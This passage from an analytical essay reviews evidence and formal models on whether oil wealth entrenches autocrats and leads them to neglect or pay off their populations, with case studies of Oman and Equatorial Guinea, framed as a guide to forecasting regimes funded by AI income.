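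Liou and Musgrave's *Refining the Oil Curse* (2014) avoids part of this dispute by studying a single shock, the 1973 oil embargo, which raised prices so sharply that several countries with undeveloped oil industries became dependent on resources. They used synthetic control, which compares each country with a weighted mix of similar countries that did not receive the windfall. They found little evidence that the money systematically prevented democratisation, and found that it contributed to democratisation in some countries. However, the method suits countries that became dependent suddenly, so the result is weaker evidence about Kuwait or Saudi Arabia, which were exporting large amounts of oil long before 1973.

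### Whether the pattern comes from the Gulf

Smith and Waldner accept that oil affects politics but argue that the effect varies too much between regions to count as a general curse. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have remained firmly autocratic. Most African producers made some progress towards democracy before stalling or sliding back. In Southeast Asia, some producers democratised and others stayed dictatorships. Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers under long-standing authoritarian rule, became democracies at the end of the twentieth century.

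Smith and Waldner trace the global link between oil and autocracy mainly to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They describe the small states on its eastern shore as a case of survivorship bias, which arises when researchers can observe only the cases that lasted. A small sheikhdom that stayed independent because of its oil appears in the data as an oil-rich autocracy, while a similar sheikhdom without oil, which a larger neighbour absorbed, does not appear at all. The data would then show a link between oil and autocracy even if oil had only preserved the country's independence and had not affected how its ruler governed. After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner no longer find evidence of a political resource curse. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* applies a related idea to Brunei, tracing the connection between oil and the regime back to the first exploration under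 colonial rule.

The Middle East may also have stayed autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Blanco and colleagues cite Herb, who found that even countries in the region without oil have low democracy scores and attributed this largely to the influence of neighbouring states.

This objection considerably weakens the statistical case, which depends heavily on a few very rich monarchies. The objection matters less for a forecaster interested in AI, who has reason to give those monarchies extra weight because they are among the closest comparisons. But if they were absolute monarchies before the oil and would not have survived as states without it, they are not evidence of what oil did to their politics.

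Oil has probably helped dictatorships last since about 1980, especially where the income per person is large and the government controls it. The Gulf states alone cannot explain this effect, because many studies using different measures find it. There is also a reasonable explanation for why studies of short-term change have not found it. However, the effect is an average across very different regions, and its size is uncertain. Mexico and Indonesia show that oil does not rule out democracy.

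### What happened when production fell

If oil money keeps dictators in power, they should become weaker as it runs out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested this in 36 countries whose oil and gas production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. They followed each country from ten years before its peak to twenty years after, using an index of electoral democracy from the Varieties of Democracy project. Their model treats a country's score in any year as a sum:

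*score = the country's usual level + that year's average for the sample + the effect of being so many years before or after the peak + error*

Before the peak, the estimated effect was flat and close to zero. After it, scores rose relative to those of the other producers, by 7 points on a 100-point scale after ten years and about 9 after fifteen. The rise was larger among countries that peaked after 1980.

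| Countries | Number | Rise in democracy score after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 9 points |
| Peaked before 1980 | 14 | 8 points (not significant) |
| Peaked after 1980 | 22 | 13 points |
| After 1980, 20 barrels a person or less | 16 | 14 points |
| After 1980, over 20 barrels a person | 6 | 20 points |

The gap between the last two groups fits the theory, but with only six countries in one of them it could easily be chance.

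Andersen and colleagues find that 33 of the 36 countries had become more democratic ten years after their peak. They count gains after removing each country's usual level and the average for the year, so a country whose score stood still while other producers' scores fell would count as a gain. The Republic of the Congo, Angola and Oman are among the countries with the largest gains, yet Freedom House still rates all three Not Free. Compared with countries that produce no oil, the countries that peaked after 1980 lost ground until the peak and then held steady. On this comparison, the decline of oil stopped them from falling further behind, but they did not catch up.

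Other trends around the peak are consistent with oil money as the cause. In the 27 countries with data, government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was about 10 percent of GDP lower after ten years. Pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive over the following six or seven years.

One of several other possible explanations is that the peak coincided with some other upheaval. Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries where this might have happened, including Mexico, whose production peaked in the year of its 1982 economic crisis, and found much the same result without them. But their list of coinciding events does not include the collapse of communism. Hungary, Romania and Albania are all in the sample, and Hungary is among the countries with the largest gains. Adjusting for each year's average would remove only part of a change concentrated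 in Eastern Europe. The result holds when any one country is left out, but this does not test for an event that affected three countries.

It is also possible that losing income of any kind weakens a dictator. A government funded by taxes may face protests in a deep recession too, and Ross notes that economic growth generally makes a democratic transition less likely. To show that losing oil rent matters in particular, one would need to compare these countries with others that lost as much revenue from ordinary taxes.

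Falling production is also an imperfect measure of falling income. Production per person peaked in the United Arab Emirates in 1972, in Qatar in 1973 and in Saudi Arabia in 1974, as the price of oil soared. Their governments took in far more money after the peak than before it, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens when a Gulf monarchy loses its oil income. The sample also leaves out Kuwait, which has huge savings, and Venezuela, where repression has intensified.

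Even with these problems, this is some of the best evidence that oil affects politics. It compares countries with their own past, as Haber and Menaldo recommended, over a period long enough for institutions to change. The result holds when Andersen and colleagues remove the most and least democratic countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman, so the Gulf monarchies do not account for it. For a forecast about AI, however, it is useful mainly as evidence about causes, because an oil field runs down regardless of what the ruler wants and income from AI need not decline in a similar way.

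### Taxes, windfalls and watching officials

Cross-country data cannot show why oil money would protect a ruler. The usual explanation is that people watch their government more closely when they pay for it. Laura Paler tested this in an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Blora, a district of Indonesia. Ross describes her study as one of the few field experiments on the resource curse. Paler gave some villagers a "taxation" treatment and others a "windfall" treatment. Only the taxation treatment led people to monitor public officials more.

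The experiment separated the source of the money from everything else that makes oil countries unusual, so it supports one step of the theory better than any comparison of Norway with Saudi Arabia could. But monitoring a local official is a much smaller act than demanding an election from a dictator, and an experiment cannot reproduce what happens when people go untaxed for decades.

Survey evidence is consistent with this. Eoin McGuirk studied 15 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and found that when a country's resource rents were higher, its citizens perceived weaker tax enforcement and wanted democratic government less. Andersen and colleagues cite Jonathan Weigel's finding that citizens in the Democratic Republic of Congo engaged more with the state when it tried to tax them.

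If this explanation is right, it matters whether a government taxes its people as well as how much money it has. An AI-funded regime that kept a broad tax it did not need might still give citizens a reason to watch how it spent the money. Its rulers would have good reason to abolish the tax to avoid that scrutiny.

### Repression and personal rule

The evidence that oil makes dictatorships harsher is thinner. In theory, oil could make them more or less harsh. Oil money pays for policemen and soldiers, and a ruler whose income does not depend on people's work loses less by jailing them. But the same money buys support, and a ruler with few opponents has less need for violence. It is hard to tell a contented population from a frightened one by counting killings and torture, because the police have little opposition to suppress in either case.

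Some studies that Ross reviews find that oil makes autocracies more closed. Georgy Egorov and colleagues report that it reduces press freedom, and Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski find that it makes autocrats less likely to establish a legislature. Ross also lists several studies suggesting that oil-rich autocrats may spend more on repression, or on the army to keep it loyal in an uprising. According to Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, natural resource income helps authoritarian leaders avoid revolutionary threats and survive those that arise. These findings better fit a ruler who prevents opposition from organising than one who constantly crushes it.

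The decline of oil allows a partial test of whether the money pays for violence. If it does, violence should ease as revenue falls. Andersen and colleagues measured killings and torture by government agents in 33 of their countries and found no change for the first ten years after the peak, even as revenue fell and protests grew. Violence then dropped sharply, after elections had become much more competitive. The delay suggests that political reform reduced the violence and that any effect of oil money was indirect. These governments also did not generally become more brutal as they lost income.

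Oil also seems to help individual leaders, as distinct from their parties or families. Jesús Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues found that oil wealth keeps authoritarian rulers in office longer. Jørgen Andersen and Silje Aslaksen found the same, and reported a similar effect for kimberlite diamonds, but found that alluvial diamonds can shorten a leader's time in office. A government can fairly easily control the deep mines that produce kimberlite diamonds, whereas people with simple tools can dig alluvial diamonds out of riverbeds. This suggests that resource wealth helps leaders when they can control who gets it.

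National oil companies make that control easier. Andersen and Ross note that many rulers used them to direct patronage and keep the transactions secret. According to another study that Ross cites, transfers to banks in tax havens rise with oil and gas rents in autocracies, but not in democracies.

None of this establishes that oil concentrates power in one person. A leader can stay in office for decades while sharing power with generals, relatives or a ruling party, and a country with a weak legislature may still have several powerful factions. Secret control over a large income would make it easier for a ruler to do without these partners, but a ruler who depends on an army still has to satisfy its commanders.

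## Why a ruler with outside income would neglect people or pay for their support

How a ruler with a large outside income treats most people depends on how many supporters the ruler must satisfy and the cheapest way to satisfy them. Formal models and rentier theory both assume that the ruler wants to stay in power and keep the money. They lead to opposite predictions, neglect and generosity, because they make different assumptions about what staying in power requires.

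### Rulers who answer to a small coalition

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divide a country's people into nested groups. The selectorate consists of those who have a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader cannot do without. It is about half the voters in a directly elected presidential system and may be a few dozen officers in a military junta.

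Leaders reward their coalition of supporters with private goods, which only its members receive, such as contracts for cronies, and with public goods, which benefit everyone. They pay for both out of taxes and "free resources", meaning income that requires little work from citizens, such as oil rent or foreign aid. A leader with 1,000 to spend can give 10 supporters 100 each, but 1,000 supporters only 1 each. Those 1,000 supporters may benefit more if the leader spends the money on a clinic that everyone can use. Leaders with small coalitions can give each member a large private reward, so they provide few public goods.

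They can also keep more of the money. A challenger can offer the leader's supporters a large sum today but cannot credibly promise to keep them after taking power. If the coalition has 100 members and the selectorate has 10,000, a defector has about a 1 percent chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. Supporters with those odds stay loyal for much less than the leader could afford to pay them.

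Public goods also affect the chance of a revolt. They make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but some, such as a free press and the right to assemble, also help people organise. A leader who fears a revolt can expand public goods to give people less reason to rebel, or cut them to make rebellion harder. Cutting them damages the economy, which reduces the income of a leader who relies on taxes but not of one who relies on oil.

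In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, leaders with fewer than 39 supporters face no credible revolt, because their people are unhappy but cannot organise. Leaders with more than 662 supporters also face no credible revolt, because their people could organise but are fairly content. Between those sizes, leaders cut public goods if they have fewer than 494 supporters and expand them if they have more. Adding free resources typically raises that threshold, so more leaders cut them. It also gives people more reason to revolt, because a democratic government would share the money that a small-coalition leader keeps.

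The model has some support in data on how long leaders last. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP roughly halves a small-coalition leader's risk of removal. Oil exports of the same value lower it by about 20 percent, but this estimate loses statistical significance when they add foreign aid to the analysis. Neither kind of income has a detectable effect on the risk for leaders with large coalitions.

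Leaders also have to worry about their own elites. In a later test of the theory, Smith (2023) finds that the direction in which a country's institutions change depends on whether the masses or the elites pose the greater threat. When both threats are high, leaders have to guess which is greater, and institutions become volatile.

The theory gives more reason to expect that citizens will lose freedoms than that their health will suffer. It treats public goods as a single quantity, so in the theory a ruler who censors newspapers also closes clinics. The public goods in the 2008 tests are free speech, a free press, freedom of assembly and transparent government. In practice, rulers can suppress these and still build hospitals, as Saudi Arabia's rulers have done.

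### Kleptocrats who divide their opponents

Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier asked in 2004 why people put up with rulers who plainly rob them. In their model, two groups must cooperate to remove the ruler. If one proposes a revolt, the ruler taxes that group punitively and uses the proceeds, along with any rent, to bribe the other. Each group expects the other to accept, so neither proposes a revolt and the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

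Oil makes this strategy easier because the ruler can threaten to pay larger bribes. The prediction is bleaker than Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's, since people may have good reason to revolt and still receive nothing. But it depends on the ruler being able to play groups off against each other. A movement that has already united them would be harder to defeat this way.

### Rulers who pay more to keep a valuable office

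Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005), in *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse*, reach a different conclusion by asking how much a ruler would pay to keep an office that oil has made more valuable. A shorter version of their model appears in a note with the same title, *Political foundations of the resource curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier 2013). The ruler chooses how much oil to extract now and how many supporters to hire, so as to maximise:

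*oil income now − wages + chance of keeping office × (oil income later − wages)*

In the model, each extra job costs the ruler a wage now and another later if he stays in power, but it also raises his chance of being there to collect the later oil income. If the oil price rises permanently, that later income is worth more, so the ruler hires more people. If the price rises only temporarily, he extracts more oil immediately and leaves less for later, which makes staying in power less valuable, so he hires fewer people. Hiring therefore depends as much on how long the ruler expects the income to last as on its size.

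The same conclusions hold for a dictator, who needs fewer supporters than an election candidate. But the model assumes that the government has no income except rent, and that public employees produce nothing and keep their jobs afterwards. The 2005 paper derived job security from the cost of firing people, but Robinson and colleagues later found an error in that derivation and acknowledged that the original model needs another reason for supporters to trust the ruler's promise.

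Public employment grew quickly in several resource booms. In Zambia, which depended on copper, it grew 7.2 percent a year between 1966 and 1980, while private employment shrank 6.2 percent a year. Trinidad and Tobago's public wage bill quadrupled between 1978 and 1982. But oil prices fell soon afterwards, and the model predicts fewer public jobs when the ruler knows a boom is temporary, so Trinidad's hiring fits the model only if its government expected high prices to last.

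Brazil provides a cleaner test, because its rules for sharing offshore oil royalties give some municipalities more than others almost at random. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) finds that the money raises incumbents' re-election rates where institutions are weak. This supports the claim that rent helps politicians keep office, although a Brazilian municipality is very different from a dictatorship.

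Robinson and colleagues assume that politicians give patronage jobs to members of their own party, clan or ethnic group, so a government could hire thousands of people and still neglect most of the country.

### Rulers who pay off the whole population

Eibl and Hertog point out that rentier theory lacks a detailed explanation of why a ruler would choose to co-opt the whole population. Doing so makes sense only if ordinary people could threaten a ruler who gave them nothing, and if benefits make them less likely to oppose him. Many formal theorists doubt the second condition because they expect healthier and better-educated people to be more capable opponents. But Eibl and Hertog cite research finding that schools can also teach political compliance.

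A ruler with outside income is expected to neglect people only in calm times. When a mass movement poses a serious threat, the ruler has a reason to pay for people's support, because giving up part of a large income is better than losing all of it. A ruler with oil can pay for both soldiers and hospitals without taxing the elite. A poor ruler facing the same threat is more likely to rely on repression.

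Eibl and Hertog also expect the benefits to outlast the threat, because cutting an established programme would give opponents a cause to rally around. This is one answer to Drago and Laine's concern that rulers will go back on their concessions.

### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates when a selfish ruler would pay. Suppose the ruler receives a rent of 100 and can spend *w* of it on welfare, up to a maximum of 50. With no welfare the chance of overthrow is *T*. Spending reduces that chance steadily, until it reaches zero at 50. The ruler keeps whatever is left, but only after surviving, and so maximises:

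*(100 − w) × (1 − T(1 − w/50))*

The first unit of spending costs the ruler one unit if the ruler survives, which has probability 1 − *T*. It also raises the chance of keeping the 100 by *T*/50, which is worth 2*T*. Spending therefore pays only if 2*T* > 1 − *T*, that is, if *T* > 1/3. Above that threshold, the best amount to spend is 75 − 25/*T*.

| Chance of overthrow without welfare (*T*) | Best welfare spending | Expected payoff with no spending | Expected payoff with best spending |
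|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 60 | 61.25 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 56.25 |
| 0.8 | 43.75 | 20 | 50.6 |

The same selfish ruler neglects people at *T* = 0.1 and spends a quarter of the rent on them at *T* = 0.5, so rulers need not differ in character to treat people differently. A moderate threat may gain people nothing, since a ruler with a 30 percent chance of being overthrown would still rather take the risk than pay for their support.

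A larger rent can make the ruler more willing to pay. If the rent rises to 1,000 and complete safety still costs 50, the threshold falls from 1/3 to about 1/21, because the ruler has far more to lose. But if people's expectations rise with the rent, so that safety always costs half of it, the threshold stays at 1/3. So a forecast that great wealth will make rulers generous out of caution depends on the cost of people's acquiescence rising more slowly than the rent.

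#### Adding a tax return

If every unit spent on welfare brings back half a unit in taxes, because healthier and better-educated people earn more, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/5. At a *T* of 0.25, the ruler would spend 25 with this return and nothing without it. At a *T* of 0.5, the ruler would spend the full 50 with the return and 25 without it. If each unit brought back more than one unit, the ruler would spend the maximum even with no threat.

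If AI removes this return, as Drago and Laine expect, the ruler in the toy model spends the same or less on people, but neglects them completely only where the threat of revolt is weak. Their forecast therefore also depends on AI protecting rulers from revolt.

#### Adding repression

Now suppose that a ruler facing a *T* of 0.5 can pay 10 for a security force that reduces it to 0.1. Welfare is no longer worth buying, and the ruler's expected payoff is 90 × 0.9 = 81, compared with 56.25 from the best welfare policy. Repression remains the better choice as long as the force costs less than 37.5.

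This assumes that the force is loyal. A government that can rely on its security services has much less reason to pay for welfare, but Eibl and Hertog note that repression can fail if those services defect or the conflict escalates. In the example, a further 31 percent chance of losing everything this way would be enough to make welfare the better choice.

*Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability* uses a fuller model, in which incumbents divide their spending between vote-buying, bullying and outright repression. It finds that windfalls make moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic and have virtually no effect on deeply entrenched ones, roughly as one would expect if rulers buy protection only when they need it. In democracies, windfalls have no effect on the political system.

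### Sharing a little and sharing a lot

The toy model assumes that every unit of spending makes overthrow less likely, but this may be wrong. In the model in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020), giving away a small share of oil wealth can trigger a conflict, while a large share can prevent one.

Brookings' *Cash for peace* attributes the result to two opposing effects of sharing the money, which leaves less to fight over but also gives opponents the means to fight. When the government shares a lot, the first effect is stronger because there is little left to gain by fighting. When it shares a little, most of the money is still there to fight over, and the opposition can now afford to fight for it.

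We can add this to the toy model. Suppose *T* is 0.5, but the first 10 units of spending raise the chance of overthrow to 0.6, after which it falls steadily to zero at 50. Spending 25, previously the best policy, now yields an expected 46.9, less than the 50 from spending nothing. The best amount is about 42, which yields 51. A ruler in this position should spend a great deal or nothing, and if the threat were even slightly weaker, spending nothing would be better.

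Cordella and Onder conclude that governments should not introduce such payments gradually. The usual practice of starting with a small project and expanding it if it works could mean starting with the most dangerous amount. In one of their examples, giving more fiscal power to the regions was instrumental in the 2005 peace agreement in Aceh, Indonesia. In another, however, a 1991 reform in Colombia that sent more money to local governments made it easier for guerrillas and paramilitaries to seize revenue and finance their operations.

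The effect of sharing revenue on conflict depends on who receives the money as well as how much they receive. Cordella and Onder find that payments to individuals prevent conflict more effectively than payments to regional governments, because a rebel movement would have to tax people to get the money. Regional governments may still be better at providing public services where people badly need them. Fetzer and Kyburz, in *Cohesive Institutions and Political Violence*, find a strong link between shared oil revenue and conflict in Nigeria, mainly in districts and periods where local governments were unelected. This suggests that local accountability can make sharing safer.

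These results show that peace is a poor measure of how well a government treats people. Some of the payments that Cordella and Onder study avert conflict by strengthening repressive regimes. Others would improve welfare if the government could commit to them in advance, but it would not be in the government's interest to make them when they came due. The results concern money that opponents can capture, so they do not show that opening a few clinics would provoke a revolt.

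### A ruler who cares slightly about the people

Most of these models assume that rulers care only about power and money. Even a very weak concern for other people could change the forecast if the ruler were rich enough. Suppose there is no threat of revolt, and a ruler with rent *R* chooses welfare spending *w* to maximise:

*ln(R − w) + a × ln(w)*

The logarithms mean that each doubling of income is worth the same, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. *a* measures how much the ruler cares about the people's income relative to the ruler's own. The ruler's best choice is *w = aR/(1 + a)*. With *a* at 0.01, the ruler gives away just under 1 percent of the rent, which is about 1 when *R* is 100 and about 990 when *R* is 100,000.

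A ruler who keeps 99 percent of an enormous income may still give away enough for everyone to live well. At the $8,000 of rent per person that Oman and Equatorial Guinea received, this ruler would give each person about $79 a year. With a thousand times as much rent, the same ruler, no kinder than before, would give each person about $79,000. Neglect in an oil state is therefore weak evidence that a far richer ruler would leave people destitute, because at oil-state incomes a ruler who cares slightly would behave much like one who does not care at all.

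The result depends heavily on the logarithms. Robinson and colleagues (2005) also let politicians care about other people, though only members of their own group, but in their model each additional dollar is worth the same however rich someone is. A politician who values other people's income at less than their own then never gives money away out of kindness. Keeping *a* at 0.01 and changing only how the value of money declines gives very different answers:

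| Value of extra money to the ruler | Value the ruler puts on extra money for the people | Gift when *R* = 100 | Gift when *R* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | Declines | 1 | 990 |
| Constant | Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | Declines | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Declines | Constant | 0 | 99,900 |

Great wealth makes the ruler generous only if the ruler eventually has little use for more money. This is plausible if the ruler spends it on palaces and yachts, but less so if the ruler wants to outspend rival states or control as much as possible, because such ambitions have no obvious limit. The calculation also assumes that giving is safe. A ruler who thinks that better-off people will organise has a reason to withhold even a trivial sum, and one who despises part of the population may have an *a* of zero or less towards them.

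If the boom that makes a ruler's gift larger also makes land or energy a thousand times more expensive, the gift may buy no more of them than before. The gift also depends on one ruler's preferences, so it could end when a successor with different preferences takes over.

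## Threats of revolt as an explanation: Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Sultan Said bin Taimur, who ruled Oman until 1970, had oil income and faced an armed rebellion, yet he spent almost nothing on his people's health or schooling. His son Qaboos faced the same rebellion and used oil money to build schools and clinics across the country. Eibl and Hertog drew their theory from this case, arguing that rulers with oil pay for broad welfare provision when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the national government. In Oman, the threat led to such provision only after a coup removed Said, who had taken the rebellion as a reason not to provide it.

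### Oman under Sultan Said

Oman began exporting oil in August 1967. According to *Economic Development*, a booklet published under Qaboos by Oman's Ministry of Information and Tourism, the government ran budget surpluses and added to its foreign assets over the next three years, while development was slow. Eibl and Hertog, who worked largely from British diplomatic records, describe Said as obsessed with staying out of debt. He started a few health and education projects and typically stalled them. In his 1968 budget, 75 percent of spending went to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

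Milmo, in *Instant Arab NHS*, describes Oman's health service at the time as one hospital with 150 beds and three American missionary doctors, plus about ten one-room clinics. Indian doctors ran the clinics single-handed, and British aid paid their salaries. Milmo puts the population at around 600,000, while Anglim (2023), in *Securing Oman for Development*, puts it at a million, so any rate per person for Oman before 1970 is partly guesswork.

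Said withheld schools partly to save money and partly because he believed education made revolt more likely. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. Many of the formal models include the same assumption.

The rebellion began in 1965 in Dhofar, Oman's southern region, as a leftist and nationalist insurgency. In 1968 its leaders became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country and the other Gulf sheikhdoms. Eibl and Hertog argue that this change turned a regional revolt into a center-seeking movement. The rebels' main grievance was that Oman remained undeveloped while its oil income grew and its neighbours became richer. Hunger and the promise of progress mattered more to ordinary fighters than Marxism did.

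In 1969 a second movement began organising discontented young people across the rest of Oman. That December the British consul general doubted that Said could stay in power beyond 1971 and deplored his refusal to provide hospitals and schools. By the middle of 1970 the Dhofar rebels seemed to be gaining the upper hand, and the second movement was sending fighters into northern towns. British diplomats and members of the Omani elite feared an imminent takeover. After the second movement attacked the armed forces in the north, Qaboos and his British backers deposed Said.

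### The coup and the schools

On 23 July 1970 soldiers chased Said through his palace in Salalah, the main town of Dhofar. According to Marriott's *The Sultan, the Imam and the Question of Oman* (2020), he barricaded himself in a room and had four bullet wounds when he signed his abdication. He spent his last two years at the Dorchester Hotel in London.

Within days Qaboos ordered schools, health facilities and water distribution. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Between 1970 and 1973 the number of schools grew from 3 to 68 and clinics from 13 to 29. The government's total spending more than doubled by 1971, from 20.6 to 46 million rials, and rose another 70 percent in 1972, when more than 40 percent of it went to development projects. By 2008 Oman had 1,283 schools and 58 hospitals, according to MEED's *Reflecting on 40 years of Sultan Qaboos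 rule*.

Some of this growth would probably have happened under any ruler, because the oil money kept increasing. Spending rose from under 80 million rials in 1973 to over 500 million in 1975, after the world oil price soared. But the policy changed before the price rose, and Said had been running surpluses. He had oil income for less than three years, so he might eventually have completed some of the projects he had stalled. But nothing in his budget or his remarks to diplomats suggests that he would have built 65 schools in three years.

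The same threat therefore led to opposite policies under two rulers. Said relied on soldiers alone, and fear of revolution led to schools being built only after people close to him removed him. Similarly, in Abu Dhabi in 1966, tribal leaders threatened to mobilise against Sheikh Shakhbut, who was reluctant to spend his oil money. His brother Zayed took over with British support and began a rapid development programme. The toy model leaves out the replacement of rulers because it has a single ruler who calculates correctly. In practice, a threat may help people only if someone can replace a ruler who responds badly to it.

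### Britain's part

According to Gardner's *Defense Sales and British Security Assistance to Oman, 1975–81*, Qaboos would not have become ruler without British support. AGDA's *Muscat and Oman* (1970), the catalogue entry for a British government file from that year, lists plans for a complete communications blackout until the royal family had chosen Qaboos, as well as instructions from Colonel Hugh Oldman to the commander of the Sultan's armed forces. The commander was to help Qaboos take the throne if the coup succeeded, and to help him recover Salalah and depose Said anyway if it failed.

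Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that this makes Oman a less typical case. Britain's fear of losing an ally to communism may have mattered as much as the ruler's fear of losing his throne. But British advice cannot be the whole explanation, because Said had ignored British advisers who urged him for years to spend more. Qaboos repeatedly asked for development projects himself, and he continued after the treaty that made Oman a British protectorate ended in 1971.

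Britain did not pay for much of it either. In April 1974 a minister told Parliament that technical assistance to Oman had cost about £160,000 in the previous financial year, and that Britain had promised up to £100,000 more for hospital equipment (Hansard, 1974). Oman's government was then spending tens of millions of rials a year, and a rial was worth more than a pound.

The diplomatic records may be biased in Qaboos's favour. Eibl and Hertog reply that diplomats who had complained about his father would have complained about him too if he had resisted development. This is reasonable, although British officials had helped to put Qaboos in power and had some reason to report that he was doing well. The number of schools is better evidence than what he told them.

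Eibl and Hertog also find that waves of nationalist unrest led rulers in the other Arabian oil monarchies to expand welfare quickly, including where there was no colonial presence and no palace coup. Saudi Arabia is the most useful comparison because Britain did not run its foreign affairs. In 1962, amid a series of nationalist plots, Crown Prince Faisal promised political reforms and better education, health care and social welfare. He delivered the welfare but not the political reforms. Welfare provision does not always prevent unrest. In Bahrain, more than half of government spending went to health and education by 1964, yet unrest kept returning.

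In Oman the government had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976, and leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the end of the decade. The government still provided for its citizens, so rulers do not always withdraw such concessions once they feel safe. Protests returned in 2011, when people demanded jobs, less corruption and less inequality, mostly without attacking the sultan. The government responded with economic concessions, modest political reforms and tough security measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) judged this response too little to quell the protests.

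### Equatorial Guinea before and after the oil

Equatorial Guinea became independent from Spain in 1968 under Francisco Macías Nguema, who made himself president for life. By common estimates his regime killed or drove abroad about a third of the population, and it singled out teachers, priests and other educated people. In 1979 his nephew Teodoro Obiang, a senior officer, overthrew him and had him executed, and Obiang has ruled ever since.

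Large-scale oil production in Equatorial Guinea did not begin until the mid-1990s, so oil did not cause the terror under Macías. By then the country had lost much of its educated class and most of its working administration. A forecaster who attributes the whole gap between Equatorial Guinea and a healthier country to oil would blame oil for much of what Macías did.

Oil gave Equatorial Guinea a high national income, but the president's circle controlled the money. US Senate investigators reported in 2004 that Riggs Bank in Washington held as much as $700 million in accounts for the government, its officials and their relatives. The government did invest heavily in roads, airports, ports, water and electricity in the 2000s. In 2026 Obiang decreed that Ciudad de la Paz, a new city on the mainland, was the official capital, although the ministries still operate from Malabo and Bata.

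The first household survey since 2006 provides the best picture of how people live. The World Bank's *Poverty & Equity Brief* (2025) reports these results for 2022:

| Poverty line | Share of population below it |
|---|---|
| $3.00 a day | 8.8% |
| $4.20 a day | 21.5% |
| National poverty line | 50.7% |
| $8.30 a day | 58.1% |

These figures do not support Eibl and Hertog's statement that the vast majority live in abject poverty, at least by 2022. Most people were below the World Bank's $8.30 poverty line for upper-middle-income countries, but fewer than one in eleven were below its line for extreme poverty. That is still a bad result after two decades of such large rents. In Malabo 36 percent of people were below the $8.30 line, compared with 63 to 66 percent in other towns and the countryside. About 31 percent of people had no access to safe water.

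Schooling looks much better, with only 3 percent of people living in a household with a school-age child out of school. But schooling and health make up nearly 10 percent of families' consumption, so the enrolment figures partly reflect what parents pay for. Public spending on health and education together is less than 2 percent of GDP. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Country Economic Memorandum 2025* (2025) puts public spending on health at 0.7 percent of GDP and on social assistance at 0.1 percent, among the lowest in the world. The country has no national social assistance programme.

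That 2 percent is a share of GDP, while the 2.1 percent that Said spent on health and education in 1968 is a share of his budget, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Equatorial Guinea's Chamber of Deputies passed a budget of about $1.9 billion for 2027 (Diarra 2026, *Equatorial Guinea Budget Passes at US$1.9B*). That is 13 or 14 percent of the $14.1 billion GDP listed by the newsletter Africa Confidential, so 2 percent of GDP could be as much as a seventh of government spending. By this rough measure Obiang's government is less stingy than Said's was, though it has had oil for about thirty years and Said had it for three.

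Equatorial Guinea's boom is over. GDP per person fell by more than half between 2014 and 2024. Oil output dropped from about 87,000 barrels a day in January 2025 to 50,000 a year later, according to Oxford Economics' *Analysis by Region* (2026). Estimates of how much the economy shrank in 2025 range from 5.4 percent, on the World Bank's country page, to 7.9 percent, from Oxford Economics. The IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea* projects a further fall of 2.7 percent in 2026. The World Bank estimates that the share of people living on less than $8.30 a day reached 61 percent in 2025.

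Andersen and colleagues found that falling oil production tends to be followed by gains in democracy, but Obiang has so far been an exception. Officially, he won the 2022 election with 94.9 percent of the vote. If a mass movement appeared now, he would have much less to offer it. The entire next budget is a little over $1,000 per person, a fraction of the yearly rent during the boom.

### Whether a missing threat explains the neglect

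Obiang has faced threats, but not of the kind that Eibl and Hertog expect to produce welfare. Separatists from the Bubi people of Bioko island attacked military posts in 1998, and the army responded with mass arrests. In 2004 foreign mercenaries planned to overthrow him and install an exiled politician. A ruler can deal with separatists by force and with plotters by paying or jailing a few people, without providing welfare to the wider population. On this reading, Equatorial Guinea fits the theory well.

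Equatorial Guinea's fit with this explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. Eibl and Hertog use the country to introduce their puzzle and do not trace its politics as they do Oman's. Macías had also killed or exiled many of the people who might have led a mass movement, and Obiang has jailed opponents since, so the absence of a threat is partly a result of how they governed. If terror both prevented opposition and destroyed the schools, weak opposition and poor schooling would occur together even if Obiang had never considered the risk of revolt when setting a budget.

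The timing differed too. The Dhofar rebels had help from leftist movements in the Arab world and beyond, and Britain worried that communists might take Oman. By the time Equatorial Guinea had large oil revenues, the Cold War had ended. No foreign power was arming a revolution there, and none had the same reason to replace a neglectful president with a generous one.

Weak administration is a less convincing explanation. Macías left Equatorial Guinea with little administration, but Oman had only three schools in 1970 and built dozens within three years. Oman could staff its first ministries with some relatively well-educated citizens, which must have helped, but Equatorial Guinea had the money to hire foreigners. Its government built airports and a new capital, so it could have built clinics too. Its failure to do so over three decades reflects its rulers' priorities more than a lack of capacity.

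Comparing two countries cannot show which of these differences mattered most, and every oil monarchy in Arabia faced a threat of revolt, so none can serve as a contrast to Oman. Eibl and Hertog therefore used worldwide data.

### How the global test works

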